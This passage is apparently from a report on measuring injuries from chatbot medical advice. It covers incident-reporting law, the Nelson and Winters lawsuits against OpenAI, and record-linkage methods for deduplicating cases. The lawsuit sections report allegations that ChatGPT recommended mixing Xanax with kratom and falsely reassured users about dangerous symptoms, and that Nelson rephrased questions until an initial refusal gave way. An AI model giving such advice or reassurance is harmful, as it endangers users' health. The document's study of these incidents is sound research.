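The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that could directly cover wrong advice from a general chatbot. Its definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A general chatbot usually isn't one of the Act's high-risk systems, so the full reporting rules for those systems wouldn't apply. Those rules may also take effect later than scheduled, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the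 main high-risk rules, in some cases to December 2027.

Companies whose general-purpose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which covers the most powerful ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Google have signed sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. A company might deny that a wrong answer is a malfunction, or that its model was involved. It also can't report an injury it doesn't know about, and no rule requires a hospital to tell it.

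California's SB 53 covers only extreme events, such as a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people (for example, through a biological weapon that a model helped to make) or a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Wrong dosing advice from a chatbot would almost certainly not qualify, even if it killed 60 people. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely. A second California law, SB 243, requires companies with companion chatbots to report every year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but this will not provide a count of injuries.

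### The Nelson and Winters lawsuits

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. They allege that on the day he died, ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom and suggested that he could add Benadryl, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, their lawyers also say that ChatGPT failed to recognize signs that he was dying and didn't tell him to get help. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave him both an unsafe instruction and a form of false reassurance.

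OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Nelson used is no longer available, ABC15 reports. The company also said that ChatGPT had at first refused to give him guidance on substance abuse, and that it "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care."

The refusal and the alleged recommendation could both have happened. In November 2023 Nelson asked about kratom because he didn't want to overdose, according to a New York Post article in AI Incident Database's *Report 6850* (2026). ChatGPT refused, and 11 seconds later he wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then." Over the next 18 months he often rephrased his questions until he got an answer. OpenAI is quoting from the beginning of this history and his parents are quoting from the end, so an investigator would need all of it.

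A toxicology report found that Nelson had probably stopped breathing because of a mix of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*. The recommendation his lawyers describe didn't include alcohol, so whether Nelson had told ChatGPT that he had been drinking matters a great deal for judging its advice. On the illustrative scale for attribution, a full log that supported the parents' account might bring the case to "probably contributed". It would still be uncertain whether he would have died without the advice, because he had been using drugs for a long time.

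Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement because of dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly said these symptoms would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, on July 13, 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors said immobility was the likely cause. Hours before the emergency, he had asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly assured him it was "not something dangerous".

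An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and shouldn't replace medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

Here too, it is hard to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Winters' relatives had urged him to see a doctor, which suggests that he might have gone if ChatGPT had not reassured him. But he had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms, so he might have stayed at home anyway. Dizziness alone could also have kept him in the chair.

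Poison centers would have no reason to record his case, and the FDA's drug system wouldn't cover it because no medicine was involved. The hospital would record the clots, but without the lawsuit, the public would probably never have heard of any link to ChatGPT.

### What lawsuits add and what they leave out

A lawsuit can supply the conversation with the chatbot, which is the evidence most often missing from a medical record. The Winters complaint quotes parts of the conversations with ChatGPT, including messages that help OpenAI, such as an October 2024 answer that advised Winters to consult a health care provider. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other, so the family's lawyers may obtain company records that no patient could export.

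A complaint is only one side's account, and it is usually unsworn. Sworn evidence comes later, when doctors, relatives and employees answer questions under oath and the other side can challenge them. If the parties settle first, the public may never see that evidence. Researchers should record what stage a case had reached when they graded it, and grade it again if new evidence comes out.

Lawsuits are a poor way to count injuries because so few injured people sue. A family has to suspect the chatbot, find the conversation, and persuade a lawyer that the injury is serious enough to justify the cost. Someone who spent one night in hospital after a bad answer would struggle to find a lawyer. The number of suits also depends on how many cases lawyers can take on. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center worked on both the Nelson and Winters suits, and Tech Justice Law (2026)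 announced three more suits against OpenAI on one day in October. A rise in filings could mean that a small group of lawyers has more staff, not that more people were injured.

Press accounts of lawsuits can add errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* described Winters' suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Nelson's parents had filed theirs ten weeks earlier. According to a Malayalam headline in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), Nelson had mixed drugs with alcohol on ChatGPT's advice. A researcher who coded only that headline would record a recommendation that the lawyers for Nelson's parents don't describe.

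### One event in several sources

A single death can result in a death certificate, a poison center record, an FDA report about the medicine, an AI Incident Database entry, a lawsuit and dozens of news stories. Adding up the totals from these sources would count that death many times. To avoid this, researchers have to give each event one ID, link every record of the event to it, and count the IDs.

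The hard part is recognizing that two records describe the same event. In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes her as a Chinese national, while EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives her name and her medicine. She is probably the Seattle woman whose family's lawsuit was mentioned at the start, but a program that compared only nationality, name and city might not match these accounts.

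Loose matching creates the opposite error, combining separate cases into one. That same month, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported on a 39-year-old Washington man who is suing OpenAI over advice about choosing and dosing medicines. A rule that matched on "Washington", "OpenAI", "medicines" and "October 2026" would merge his case with that of the woman from Seattle.

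Statisticians handle this by weighing each detail according to how much it reveals. Let **m** be the chance that a detail agrees when two records describe the same event, and **u** the chance that it agrees when they don't. If the details are independent of one another, then:

**Odds of a match = starting odds × (m ÷ u) for each detail that agrees × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − u) for each that differs**

The values below are invented.

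| Detail | m | u | Effect on the odds if it agrees | Effect if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI product | 95% | 70% | × 1.4 | × 0.17 |
| State | 95% | 10% | × 9.5 | × 0.06 |
| Age, within a year | 90% | 3% | × 30 | × 0.10 |
| Medicine or chemical | 90% | 5% | × 18 | × 0.11 |
| Month and year of the injury | 80% | 5% | × 16 | × 0.21 |

A match on age is much stronger evidence that two records describe the same event than a match on ChatGPT, which most of the known cases involve. Suppose that one in 1,000 pairs of records describes the same event. If all five details agree, the odds rise to about 111 to one in favor of a match. If the product and state agree but the other three details differ, as they seem to for the Seattle woman and the Washington man, the odds fall to about 1/34 of their starting value.

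The date used to match records must be the date of the injury. Nelson's death, the first article and the lawsuit fall in three different months, so matching by publication date would split his records. When both records have a court case number, it is a better way to match them than any of these details.

Some pairs of records will remain possible duplicates, so researchers can report the total as a range. If merging the clear matches leaves 40 events, and five separate pairs might be duplicates, the total is between 35 and 40. Researchers also have to decide whether to count events or people. The mother and son who breathed the same fumes in the earlier example would have two NPDS records, but the AIID would probably list one incident.

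Merging also shows which cases are on more than one list, which might suggest using capture-recapture to estimate the cases on none. With the AIID and the press, that would fail. The AIID depends on published sources, so nearly all its cases are in the press already. If every case on the second list is also on the first, the overlap m in the Chapman formula equals n2, and the formula becomes:

**N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (n2 + 1) − 1 = n1**

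With 36 cases in the press, the estimate would be 36, no matter how many injuries journalists had not heard about. Researchers would have to compare press cases with a list that doesn't depend on publicity, such as poison center cases in which staff had asked every caller about AI advice.
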